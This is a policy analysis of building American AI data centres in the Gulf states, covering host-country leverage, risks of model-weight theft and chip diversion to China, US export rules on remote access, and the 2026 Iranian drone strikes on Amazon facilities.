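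The United States would protect a Gulf state because it could not accept losing the data centres there, so the state would have leverage without threatening to cut the power or making any other threat. An American president who might otherwise stay out of a regional conflict would have a reason to join it.

Brookings calls the analogy imperfect and thinks AI data centres are unlikely to become as concentrated as chipmaking. They are also easier to replace, because many countries can build one in two or three years if they can get chips and power, while very few companies can make the most advanced chips.

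Aschenbrenner drew nearly the opposite lesson from chipmaking. He would have liked more chip factories in the United States, but thought it mattered more to have the data centres there. He compared making chips abroad to having uranium deposits abroad, and putting an AGI data centre abroad to building and storing nuclear weapons there. The comparison fits a site that holds the weights of a very dangerous model, but it fits much less well if the site runs ordinary customer services or if its operator can delete the weights before anyone else gets them.

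The Gulf's likely share of the world's computing power is far below Taiwan's share of advanced chips. Soliman expects the six Gulf monarchies to receive 5 to 10 per cent of new AI chips over the next decade. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that a host with even a single-digit share could do real harm if it could credibly take that share offline, and compare this to oil exporters' power through OPEC. This is plausible while computing power is scarce, because there would be little spare capacity to replace what was lost. But the Gulf's AI hosts have no arrangement like the production targets that OPEC's members agree on.

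A site with a small share of the world's computing power can still hold a large share of one laboratory's. The laboratory in the example keeps a fifth of its capacity in Abu Dhabi, although that gigawatt is a small part of what American companies plan to build. The United States as a whole could absorb losing it, but the laboratory might fall behind its competitors. This gives its managers some reason to limit their dependence on the site, but they may accept more than Washington would because they don't bear the damage to American foreign policy.

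Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend working with the Gulf while spreading data centres among a wider group of partners, mainly democracies. They argue that the United States, after spending heavily to bring chipmaking home from one dangerous region, should not move the next critical technology to another. CNAS recommends keeping frontier training in the United States and its closest allies.

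Both proposals would reduce a host's leverage. Spreading sites among several countries limits how much any one government can shut down. If frontier training stays at home, a host that cuts the power interrupts services to customers but doesn't stop the next model. The laboratory in the example would have much less reason to give in if it used its Abu Dhabi gigawatt only for customers in the region and kept enough spare capacity elsewhere to serve them slowly for two years. But paying for that spare capacity every year would use up some of the savings that drew it to the Gulf.

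## Would models and chips be easier to steal or divert in the Gulf?

A foreign intelligence service would probably find it easier to steal an AI model from a data centre in the Gulf than from one in the United States. But it would be hard to move tens of thousands of chips from a licensed Gulf campus to China unnoticed, and no large case of this appears to be on the public record. A Chinese company could more simply rent computing time in the Gulf, which American export rules generally allowed until November 2026.

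Each route would give China something different. Thieves who copy a model's weights get a model that may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but they need their own chips to run it. Smuggled chips can train and run any model for years. Rented chips can do the same work only until the operator ends the contract, but by then the customer may have trained a model it can keep.

### Copying model weights

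American data centres are vulnerable to theft too. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, an Institute for AI Policy and Strategy report that draws on 21 experts in cyber and hardware security, concludes that new AI data centres are not on track to withstand the most capable state attackers. Chinese state hackers have stayed undetected inside important American networks for months or years. When an attacker breached OpenAI in 2023, the company did not tell the authorities, because it believed the attacker was acting alone.

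An attack over the internet can start anywhere, so a data centre's location makes little difference to it. Location matters more when an attacker needs someone near the machines. Data centres depend on technicians and contractors who replace servers and maintain the cooling. Shah and Feldman (2026), in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*, argue that these workers could tamper with hardware anywhere, but more easily abroad, where oversight is weaker and American regulators have no jurisdiction.

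The host country's intelligence service could recruit local employees without fear of arrest, and its government could order a local company to cooperate. No foreign service has these advantages at a data centre in Texas. The UAE has also paid for advanced hacking skills. In 2021 three former American intelligence and military personnel agreed to pay more than $1.6 million to settle criminal charges over hacking work that benefited the Emirati government. The case isn't evidence that the UAE has tried to steal from an American AI laboratory, and trying to do so would put its supply of chips at risk.

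American investigators would also have less freedom to act in the Gulf. In Texas the FBI can watch a suspected spy and search a building with a warrant, but in Abu Dhabi it would need help from a government that might itself be a suspect. Konstantin Pilz, who studies the chip industry, told Transformer in late 2024 that China would find it "a lot easier" to steal models trained abroad, partly for this reason. Yusuf Mahmood of the research organisation RAND also expected model weights to be significantly harder to secure abroad. Both were giving expert judgements, and neither estimated the size of the difference.

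Shared buildings are a smaller problem for the big Gulf campuses, because a campus built for a few known tenants is easier to control than a rented floor in Kuala Lumpur. Shah and Feldman warn about colocation, in which several companies rent space in the same data centre, sometimes with their servers inches apart. More than 90 per cent of the world's public data centres work this way, although they hold only about a fifth of its computing capacity. Shah and Feldman worry most about South-East Asia, where American and Chinese companies are competing for scarce space. An American company that rented space in an ordinary commercial data centre in Dubai or Riyadh would still need to know which other companies were using the building.

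A frontier model's weights are harder to steal in any country because they fill terabytes, far more than a spy could memorise. If a laboratory let no more than 100 gigabytes a day leave the machines holding a two-terabyte model, a thief would need 20 days to copy it out over the network, which would give the laboratory time to notice. IAPS therefore considers weights unusually easy to defend, but only if the operator builds in the protection, which is cheaper during construction than afterwards.

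An AI lab can also limit what could be stolen from a Gulf data centre by using it only to serve customers in the region and keeping unreleased models in the United States. Training models in the Gulf would expose each new model to theft before its release.

The US government has no general rule on how companies must protect model weights abroad. The Diffusion rule of January 2025 would have restricted where companies could store the weights of the most advanced models, and required safeguards such as keeping them on separate servers from other companies' data. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS also removed the export classification for model weights when it formally removed the unenforced rule in November 2026. The government can still set security conditions when it licenses the chips, as IAPS recommends.

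### G42's Chinese ties

China is the largest trading partner of both the UAE and Saudi Arabia, so American officials have worried that technology sent to the Gulf might end up in China. They worried most about G42, which had worked with the Chinese genetics company BGI and used equipment from Huawei, a Chinese technology company under heavy American export restrictions. G42's investment arm also owned shares in ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok.

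The New York Times reported in November 2023 that the CIA and other American agencies had issued classified warnings about G42's work with Chinese companies. Officials feared that G42 could pass advanced American technology to those companies or to the Chinese government. Because the warnings were classified, outsiders could not check how far they rested on evidence of actual transfers rather than concern about possible ones.

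G42 then said it would replace its Chinese equipment, and in February 2024 its investment arm said it had sold its Chinese holdings. G42 gave further security assurances when Microsoft invested in it that year. These steps removed its most visible ties to China, although Sheikh Tahnoon reportedly kept the investments through another fund.

By July 2026 Washington trusted G42 enough to let it and its cloud company, Core42, receive advanced chips without individual licences. The approval expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it, and the two companies will have to apply again if they have not "become U.S. companies" by then. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS did not define that phrase.

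The approval is only limited evidence that the earlier fears were wrong. In the Federal Register, BIS justified its better treatment of the UAE partly by the country's export controls. But it also cited Emirati help in the war with Iran and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States, neither of which is relevant to whether G42 can keep sensitive technology secure.

### Shipping chips onward to China

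A smuggler who buys chips in the United States has to get them past American customs officers. Chips in the Gulf have already left the United States, and customs officers in the host country enforce that country's law, which may not cover the chips. Malaysia's trade ministry, for example, said in June 2025 that servers with Nvidia chips were not controlled goods under Malaysian law, according to Fortune (2025).

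The UAE has a better system on paper. BIS calls the country a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade and keeps an export control officer there. But the UAE is also one of the world's busiest trading hubs, and BIS acknowledges that smuggling networks could exploit its ports and airports. In January 2025 an unnamed source told Reuters that organised smugglers had moved AI chips to China from countries including Malaysia, Singapore and the UAE.

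Most of the well-documented diversion cases ran through South-East Asia. In early 2025 Singapore was investigating a suspected fraud involving servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Its government said the investigation began with an anonymous tip and was not directly tied to American export controls (Fortune, 2025). Nvidia had already asked the server makers Dell and Super Micro to check whether customers in the region still had the machines they had bought. Chips have also reached buyers in China whom Washington had specifically restricted, according to *Blacklisted Chinese universities procured Nvidia chips, records show* (Yang, 2026).

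The smuggling that Reuters' source described did not necessarily involve a licensed data centre. Small traders can resell servers and disappear, but a large Gulf campus has a known address, and its owner needs Washington's permission for the next delivery of chips. If G42 lost 10,000 chips to smugglers, it might never receive another 100,000. American cloud companies also run most of the computing capacity going to the UAE, and they would risk prosecution at home for diverting chips.

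This makes large-scale smuggling from a licensed Gulf site unlikely. The lack of a known case is only weak further evidence, because the biggest Gulf chip agreements date from May 2025 or later and there has been little time for a diversion to happen and be discovered.

Since January 2026, under a rule in the Federal Register, BIS has considered licences case by case for exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and less advanced chips. A Chinese company that can buy an H200 legally has less reason to pay a smuggler. But it still can't legally buy the newer chips that Gulf states want for their largest campuses.

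### The Megaspeed affair

The largest suspected case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore. It was formerly called 7Road International, which Tom's Hardware describes as a Chinese gaming company with ties to the state. Megaspeed became Nvidia's biggest customer in South-East Asia. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. If a one-gigawatt data centre costs $50 billion, and computing equipment makes up four-fifths of that, $12 billion would equip about 0.3 gigawatts.

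*Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal* (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026) reports that American officials noticed suspicious activity in 2024. In February 2025 Singapore began its own investigation into possible false declarations over server purchases. The Americans asked Nvidia for its sales records in May, and Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June. Officials later inspected the company and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang, who left at the end of August. In October 2025 the Republican senator Tom Cotton asked the Commerce Department to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to American chip companies.

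Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reported that the government confirmed in November 2026 that the Justice Department was leading the investigation. In December, CBS News' *Executive who worked with Megaspeed charged with diverting Nvidia tech to China* (2026) reported the indictment of Shuwei Shao, the head of an unnamed Chinese electronics company that worked with Megaspeed. The indictment accuses him of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, which prosecutors still have to prove.

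There are two main suspicions about Megaspeed, and they require different evidence. One is that chips went to China. Megaspeed imported more hardware than its declared data centres seemed able to hold, which is consistent with smuggling, but the equipment could also have been in storage or the declarations out of date. It also bought equipment worth thousands of times its available cash without explaining who had paid, according to Thairath Online. The other suspicion is that chips stayed in Malaysia and Indonesia and served Chinese customers remotely, according to a New York Times article summarised by Cherney for Reuters. Such remote access could have been legal at the time.

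Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Nvidia previously said that it had found no evidence of diversion, but its former chief executive's reported relationship with Alice Huang is a good reason to want an independent investigation.

None of the reported sites is in the Gulf, but the affair is relevant there because Megaspeed was a large, visible customer, and Nvidia kept selling to it for months after officials became suspicious. An unexplained source of money would be a weaker warning sign with a Gulf buyer, because a state fund can pay for billions of dollars' worth of chips.

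### Renting to Chinese customers

A company that rents computing power can send its data to a distant data centre, train a model there and download the result. In January 2009 BIS issued an opinion that its export regulations did not cover supplying computing power in this way, and confirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

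In June 2025 Malaysia was checking reports that a Chinese company had used Nvidia servers in the country to train AI models. The government said that data centres were "free to make their own commercial decisions", but that evading export controls was illegal. Janet Egan of CNAS told The Cipher Brief in May 2025 that cloud access concerned her more than smuggling in the new Gulf deals. She argued that inspections can reveal missing chips, but that it is harder to find out who is really using a data centre, especially if the customer is a shell company.

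A Chinese company could try the same thing in America. In 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify foreign customers who train AI models, but it never put the proposal into effect. A Gulf site adds a local operator, which may have close business ties to China and need customers for thousands of chips. The host government may also want good relations with Beijing. Pilz also suggested that a Gulf state could train a model itself and send it to China, in which case no Chinese customer would appear in the operator's records.

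### The rules of May and November 2026

BIS dealt first with Chinese companies that get chips through foreign subsidiaries. On 31 May 2026 it issued guidance confirming that exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under an American arms embargo (group D:5), such as China. The requirement applies wherever the subsidiary operates, and Mondaq gives the UAE as one example.

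BIS had introduced the requirement in November 2023, and the Diffusion rule later moved it to another part of the regulations, as CM Trade Law explains. When BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion rule in May 2025, some exporters wondered whether the requirement had lapsed too. The guidance confirmed a year later that it still applied, but did not require genuine data-centre operators to stop using or servicing chips they already had.

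The May guidance still left Chinese companies free to rent chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this with an interim final rule meant to treat remote access more like physical shipments. BIS released the rule for public inspection on 16 November and brought it into force three days later, while still taking comments. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

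The rule applies to data centres abroad, "wherever located", that supply a significant volume of computing power to companies from Macau or countries under an arms embargo. That is much broader than Johnson's description of it as covering data centres in embargoed countries. The licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and under American export law "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable. If a data centre takes on a large Chinese customer after the chips have arrived, its owner or operator must get the licence. BIS will decide applications case by case, so the rule isn't an outright ban.

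"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. That is less than 0.2 per cent of the half a million chips that a one-gigawatt campus might hold. An operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's work among several sites that share resources as one system, because BIS counts them together. Computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for social media users, is exempt.

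The rule adds a licence requirement for five countries where BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal, namely Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The Gulf states are not on this list, but this does not mean that BIS considers them safer, because Saudi Arabia and Qatar were already subject to licensing as part of country group D:4. BIS took the UAE out of that group in July 2026 but kept a separate licence requirement for it, with exceptions for approved buyers.

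| Who receives the chips | Licence to receive advanced chips? | Licence to supply a large Chinese customer? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies | No | Yes |
| G42 and Core42 in the UAE | No, until 6 April 2027 | Yes |
| Eight listed American companies in the UAE, including Microsoft and OpenAI | No | Yes |
| Any other company in the UAE | Yes | Yes |
| Any company in Saudi Arabia or Qatar | Yes | Yes |
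| American companies in the five added countries | No, if the exporter files reports | Yes |
| Other companies in the five added countries | Yes | Yes |

The control on Chinese customers is therefore the main change for the Gulf. BIS put it in the part of the export regulations that restricts particular uses and users, which the July approvals do not override. Microsoft can bring chips into Abu Dhabi without a licence, but it needs one before using them to supply a large Chinese company.

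Data centres that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster notes that BIS also makes contestable claims about whether some earlier arrangements of this kind were legal. A Gulf operator with a long-standing Chinese customer might need legal advice about its past business as well.

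The Bureau of Industry and Security also threatens tighter chip controls, import restrictions or a lower status under the export rules for countries that tolerate evasion. The UAE has the most to lose of the Gulf states, since it received its higher status only in July.

The rule has gaps. A Chinese company can rent fewer than 760 H100s without triggering it, and might hide a larger rental by using a shell company. The rule does cover computing done "for" a Chinese company, so an operator can't avoid it by running the training job itself. But a Gulf company that trained a model for its own use and later shared it with a Chinese partner would be much harder to catch. Because the rule works through exports, it also appears not to cover a data centre in Texas that rents American chips to a Chinese customer.

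### How the safeguards work

Gulf data centres already have strict entry rules, and many bar Chinese nationals, according to Georgia Adamson of CSIS, who visited one in the UAE and told The Cipher Brief that its security was robust in many ways. Such a ban is a crude protection against theft, because spies can have any nationality and people can log in from elsewhere. The operator also has to limit which employees can reach the machines remotely, and record what they do. Adamson estimated that American hyperscalers were operating about 80 per cent of the computing capacity going to the UAE, so they would control most of the remote access.

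Customer checks are the main defence against hidden rental. The November rule requires data centres to look into customers' direct and indirect Chinese ownership, much as a bank has to find out who owns a company before opening an account. Checks on paper may not be enough. Egan pointed out that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, had produced many for Huawei because it failed to see through a shell company. An operator can also look at how a customer behaves. If a small software firm in Dubai suddenly wants a thousand chips for three months, the operator should ask what they are for and who is paying.

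Inspectors can compare the chips in a building with the delivery records. They may also want to see customer files and security procedures. BIS said in 2024 that it might require these from data centres seeking advance approval (Export Compliance Daily, 2024). Inspection works better at a few large campuses than at hundreds of small sites. It also depends on the Commerce Department having enough trained staff, and Adamson was unsure whether it did when the Gulf deals began.

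Chips could also help verify their own location. In one proposed method, a trusted computer nearby sends the chip a coded message that only that chip can answer, and measures how long the reply takes. No signal can travel faster than light, so a reply within ten milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,500 kilometres away. A computer in Abu Dhabi could therefore confirm that a chip was not in China, which is farther away. Some members of Congress want to require location checks.

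These checks would make smuggling harder, because the seller would learn that a chip had gone missing without waiting for an inspection. They would not reveal a theft of model weights, and a chip in Abu Dhabi would pass the checks even if its user was in Beijing.

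## Can a data centre in the Gulf be protected from attack?

Gulf states can shoot down most of the drones and missiles fired at them, but in a long war some will get through. A single hit can put a data centre out of action. Iran damaged three Amazon data centres in the region in March 2026, and Amazon never recovered some of its customers' data. The UAE has kept building since then, but it will probably spread its largest AI project over several sites.

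### The strikes of March 2026

On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran and killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Before sunrise the next day, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank. Another strike landed near an Amazon site in Bahrain and damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage, disrupted power and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting.

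Banking, payments, delivery apps and business software failed across the region, Kahn reported in Fortune (*Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026). Government bodies also relied on the damaged services, according to The National (*Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services*, 2026). Amazon advised customers to restore their systems from backups in other parts of the world, ideally Europe.

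Amazon warned in early March that repairs would take a long time. Iran struck an Amazon site in Bahrain again on 1 April, according to News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026). That month Amazon lost a second "availability zone" in the country, which took its whole Bahraini cloud region offline.

An availability zone is a group of data centres that is physically separate from the others in its region, so that if one zone fails, the rest can take over. Chan (2026) explains in *Iran's revenge* that Amazon keeps a region's zones within 100 kilometres of each other so that connections between them are fast. The separation works well against a fire or a local power cut, but an enemy that can reach one zone can usually reach them all.

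On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain, or only in one of its three Emirati zones. It was still working on the other two Emirati zones, and said its next update on Bahrain would come in early 2027 (Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*). More than six months after the first strikes, neither the Bahraini nor the Emirati region was working normally.

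Iran's Fars News Agency said Iran deliberately targeted the Bahraini site "to identify the role of these centers" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The American military uses Amazon's cloud, and runs Anthropic's Claude models on it for some intelligence tasks. It is not known whether the damaged sites were used for any of this work, and RUSI thinks it highly unlikely that Iran knew. RUSI suggests that Iran also wanted to disrupt daily life and damage the Gulf's reputation as a safe place to invest. Those aims fit the wider campaign, in which Iran attacked ports, airports and oil facilities as well as military bases.

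The uncertainty about who uses a data centre matters legally, because the laws of war protect one that does only civilian work. An attacker may strike one that also does military work, but only if the military gain outweighs the harm to civilians. Cloud companies don't publish where each customer's work runs, and they can move it between sites. An American company could keep military work out of its Gulf data centres, but this would protect them only if the enemy believed it and cared about the law.

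### The threat to Stargate UAE

On 31 March, a day before the second strike in Bahrain, Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they would target American companies. They named 18 technology companies as "legitimate targets", including Nvidia, Oracle, Cisco and G42, according to w.media's *Iran directly threatens Stargate UAE* (2026). All four are partners in the Stargate UAE cluster.

A few days later Brigadier General Ebrahim Zolfaghari threatened the cluster itself in a video. The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) quotes him as promising its "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States carried out its threats against Iranian power plants and other civilian infrastructure. The video included a map of the site, which the partners had not made public. Two people confirmed the location to Reuters, whose report appeared in The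 Straits Times. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran had already attacked.

A ceasefire followed in early April, and Iran does not appear to have struck the campus. The threat was conditional, so this doesn't show that Iran lacked the means or the will to carry it out.

### Why the buildings are hard to defend

A data centre is easy to find and can't move. The Abu Dhabi campus was to cover 26 square kilometres, and anyone can follow its construction on satellite images. Iran's best-known attack drone, the Shahed-136, flies to a set of coordinates and explodes there (DroneXL, 2026), so its operators need only an accurate map to aim it at a data centre.

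The most fragile equipment is often outside the building. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, and the chillers that remove that heat usually stand on the roof or beside the walls, close to the generators and transformers. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told the Financial Times that destroying some of the chillers could take a site fully offline. Data centres have guards, fences and cameras, but these are meant to keep out intruders on the ground.

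An enemy could disrupt a data centre without hitting it, by bombing the power station or cutting the undersea cables that connect the region to the rest of the world. Seventeen cables pass through the Red Sea, where Iran's Houthi allies in Yemen have renewed their threats. Without the cables, the data centre could continue a training run while it had power, but it could not serve distant customers.

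Drones are also much cheaper than the missiles that armies often use against them. An Iranian Shahed drone costs roughly $20,000 to $50,000, according to Robotics Press' *Iranian Drone Strikes on Gulf Infrastructure Force Regional Air Defense Recalculation*. An American Patriot air-defence missile costs about $4 million, according to CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*. Iran could build 80 to 200 Shaheds for the price of one Patriot.

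The UAE detected 1,422 drones between 1 and 8 March. Firing one Patriot at each would have cost about $5.7 billion, while the drones would have cost Iran $28 million to $71 million. Air forces have cheaper ways to shoot down drones, so the actual cost was certainly lower, but no country could afford to rely on Patriots alone.

Ukraine counters Shahed drones more cheaply, with small interceptor drones that cost $2,000 to $4,000 each and, according to its officials, succeed more than 60 per cent of the time. At that rate, a defender needs fewer than two interceptors on average for each Shahed, at a cost of less than $7,000. CSIS recommends that the American military adopt the same approach. However, interceptor drones can't stop ballistic missiles, and the UAE also faced 246 missiles that week.

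The supply of interceptor missiles limits the defence of a data centre more than their cost does. Even a $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a $30 billion cluster, but it can't then be used to protect an airport or a city.

### How good the defences would have to be

*The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf's Grand AI Plans* (Soliman, 2026) reports that Iran launched 5,208 drones and 2,201 ballistic missiles in the war up to 6 May. Of these, 253 drones and 150 missiles hit something, so about 95 per cent of the drones and 93 per cent of the missiles failed to get through. Soliman concludes that defending AI data centres is "eminently feasible at present".

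That is too optimistic for a site that an enemy badly wants to destroy. Suppose each drone has a 5 per cent chance of getting through, whatever happens to the others:

| Drones aimed at one site | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 20 | 64% |
| 50 | 92% |

If 20 drones attacked a data centre, the defenders would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of stopping each one to keep the chance of any getting through below 10 per cent.

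The true risk could be lower, because a drone that gets through may hit a car park, a campus with several separate cooling systems could survive some damage, and defences built around one site might do better than the regional average. It could also be higher, because an average understates the risk on days of heavy attack. Iran launched 1,206 drones and missiles on 1 March, at least three times as many as on any other day that week, and hit the Amazon data centres that day.

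### The protections available

Soliman describes two ways to organise air defence. A state can put dedicated weapons around each large data centre, or it can rely on the national system that also protects cities and bases. Dedicated weapons are easier to justify for a five-gigawatt cluster than for a 50-megawatt site that serves local businesses. A national system protects everything at once, but it costs more, and during a large attack its operators must divide their attention among all the sites it covers.

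Builders can also make the sites themselves harder to disable:

| Protection | How it helps | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence missiles | Stop drones and ballistic missiles | Expensive and in short supply |
| Interceptor drones | Stop large numbers of cheap drones | Can't stop ballistic missiles; need trained crews and good sensors |
| Electronic jamming | Makes drones lose their way | Some drones resist it |
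| Blast-resistant concrete | Protects the chips | Leaves outdoor equipment exposed |
| Building underground | Hides and shields the chips | Heat and power still have to pass through the surface |
| Spare power and cooling | Keeps the site running after a partial hit | A large attack can destroy the spares too |
| Several smaller sites | Limits the loss from any one strike | More places to defend |

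Some drones used in the Gulf may already be able to resist jamming. CSIS reports that debris found in the UAE may have come from a Russian-made version of the Shahed with jam-resistant navigation.

Emirati officials are considering putting facilities for the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. That is practical for a small store of government records, but an underground gigawatt cluster would still need cooling equipment to remove about a gigawatt of heat, and much of that equipment would have to be outside. Brookings accepts that such measures are available, but doubts that they would reliably withstand a long campaign by cheap drones or an attack on the power supply.

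### What the war changed

The UAE has changed its plans but has not abandoned them. Reuters reported in September that the five-gigawatt campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Three of its sources said the new design included interceptors and jamming equipment. The first gigawatt is expected to go ahead at the original site, with some extra protection from air attack. G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviewed the project's details.

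Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* reports that Khazna, the G42 company building the campus, has since finished the first two buildings, with 200 megawatts of capacity, and begun to commission them. It was also preparing for the next phase. Construction is better evidence of commitment than statements are, but work on those 200 megawatts began before the war, so the next four gigawatts will be a harder test of that commitment.

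Investors have also stayed. The American firm Brookfield confirmed that its $20 billion data-centre partnership with the Qatar Investment Authority would go ahead. Lee (2026) reported in November, in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, that OpenAI had signed new agreements in Abu Dhabi covering energy, investment and government services. Regional funds were reportedly discussing a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion.

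The hyperscalers have been more cautious. In May Soliman wrote that most had said little about their plans and that some were waiting to see how the war ended. His industry sources expected work to speed up again once the outlook was clearer. He counted 8 to 10 gigawatts of planned AI capacity in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, but this includes national targets as well as announced projects.

Soliman argues that threats can strengthen a country's commitment to an industry, as they did with Taiwan's chipmakers and Ukraine's drone makers. These examples explain why Gulf governments would keep building data centres, but Taiwan and Ukraine were developing industries at home, whereas an American cloud company can build in Finland instead. Soliman accepts that the company's shareholders will tolerate less risk than Abu Dhabi will. In many Gulf projects the host state provides the capital, which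 narrows that difference because the American company has less to lose if a drone hits the building.

MEPEI's *Navigating AI in the Gulf* reports that Steve Witkoff, President Trump's envoy, said the Gulf now carried a "risk premium" because its data centres might be blown up. Investors may ask for higher returns and insurers for higher premiums, while builders have to pay for stronger walls and air defences. The Carnegie study found that costs like these and a six-month delay would cancel the UAE's small financial advantage.

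### Are American data centres any safer?

American data centres are exposed too. More than 300 are clustered in Northern Virginia, a short drive from the Pentagon, and carry an estimated 70 per cent of the world's internet traffic, according to Balents (2026, *The Infrastructure of AI Is a Weapon Now. The Policy Isn’t Ready*). She adds that the Pentagon has not yet extended Golden Dome, its planned missile-defence system, to AI data centres.

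Data centres in America would be much harder for an enemy to bomb than those in the Gulf. Virginia is about 10,000 kilometres from Iran, far beyond the range of a Shahed drone, while Abu Dhabi is just across the Gulf. Russia and China have missiles that can reach Virginia, but firing them would start a war between nuclear powers. The more realistic danger in America is sabotage, perhaps with small drones launched nearby, and a Gulf site faces it too.

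A stronger reply is that companies don't have to depend on one building. Haranas (2026) reports in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* that most of Amazon's customers in the two regions got their systems running elsewhere, from backups or by copying data they could still reach. Customers who permanently lost data had stored it only in places Amazon could not restore. RUSI notes that this weakens the case for laws that require data to stay inside one country, because customers who obey them may have no backup beyond the enemy's reach.

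Training can recover in a similar way. Laboratories regularly save copies of a model while they train it. If a strike stops a 90-day run on day 60, and the laboratory sent its latest copy abroad the day before, it loses one day of progress. It can then finish in 31 days on another cluster of the same size, or in about 62 days on a cluster half that size.

Saved copies prevent a strike from destroying a model, but a strike could still delay it, because the laboratory needs that other cluster and the destroyed chips may take a long time to replace.

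Spreading the Abu Dhabi campus over several sites would make it safer, but perhaps less attractive to a laboratory that wanted all five gigawatts in one place. Inference would still work well, because each site can answer requests separately. The largest training runs are harder to split between distant buildings because they need very fast connections between chips.

### Would Washington have to defend them?

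The United States already has forces in the UAE, Qatar, Bahrain and Saudi Arabia. A large data centre beside Al Dhafra air base would give those forces more to protect, and a future president might find it harder to withdraw them.

Soliman wants Gulf states to protect computing with the same priority as energy facilities, either under agreements with the United States or through a joint Gulf defence system. An agreement with the United States would be a new American commitment, even without extra troops. Gulf states can pay for much of the defence, but they would still want American missiles, and in a shortage Washington would have to decide whether to send them or keep them for its own forces. More weapons in a crowded sky also increase the risk of friendly fire. In the first week of the war, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

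The events of March are weak evidence of whether the United States would fight to protect a data centre, because it was already at war with Iran when the first drones hit. The threat against Stargate UAE is more informative, because Zolfaghari was trying to use an American company's project to deter an American attack on Iranian power plants. The United States had not attacked the plants by May, though there is no evidence that the threat was the reason. If American laboratories had several gigawatts of frontier compute within Iran's range, a president would have more to lose by ordering such an attack.

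How far Washington felt obliged to defend a data centre would depend on what the site was used for. If it only ran AI models for customers in the region, the United States could treat its loss as a commercial matter for the owners and the host country. That would be much harder if a laboratory were training its next frontier model there and had nowhere else to finish it.

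## How did Washington restrict Gulf data centres before May 2025?

Before May 2025 the US government restricted Gulf data centres mainly by controlling exports of American chips. From November 2023 exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to the Gulf, and Microsoft was still waiting for some of the licences for its largest Gulf project five months after announcing it. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the Diffusion rule, which would have limited how much computing power could go to most countries. The Trump administration dropped it two days before companies had to comply. These measures did not ban American data centres in the Gulf or stop Gulf investors from paying for data centres in the United States.

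### The licence requirement of 2023

Washington's chip export controls applied to China before they reached the Gulf. In October 2022 BIS required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China, because it expected the Chinese armed forces to use them for weapons design, military planning and surveillance. Chinese companies could still try to buy the chips through subsidiaries in countries the rule did not cover.

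A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) extended the requirement to country groups D:1, D:4 and D:5. The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were all in D:4, so from 17 November 2023 an exporter needed permission to ship an Nvidia H100 to any of them. The rule exempted countries that Washington also listed among its close partners, such as Israel.

BIS adopted a presumption of approval for shipments to the Gulf, unless the buyer was a subsidiary of a Chinese company, and a presumption of denial for shipments to China. But officials could still delay an application, attach conditions or reject it, so an American company could no longer promise a Gulf partner a large cluster without knowing what officials would decide.

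### Sam Altman's plan for the UAE

In late 2023, at about the time the requirement took effect, OpenAI's Sam Altman began pitching a plan to expand the world's supply of chips and data centres, partly with Emirati money. Metz and Mickle described the plan in a September 2024 New York Times article, *Behind OpenAI’s Audacious Plan to Make AI Flow Like Electricity*, based on interviews with nine people close to the talks. According to the Oman Observer's reprint (2024), Altman wanted the UAE to fund several chip factories, which can cost up to $43 billion each. He and his colleagues also discussed building data centres in the UAE, which had spare electricity.

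Altman told executives at the chipmaker TSMC that the full plan would cost $7 trillion, which they thought absurd. OpenAI later said it had never considered projects on that scale and was exploring projects in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

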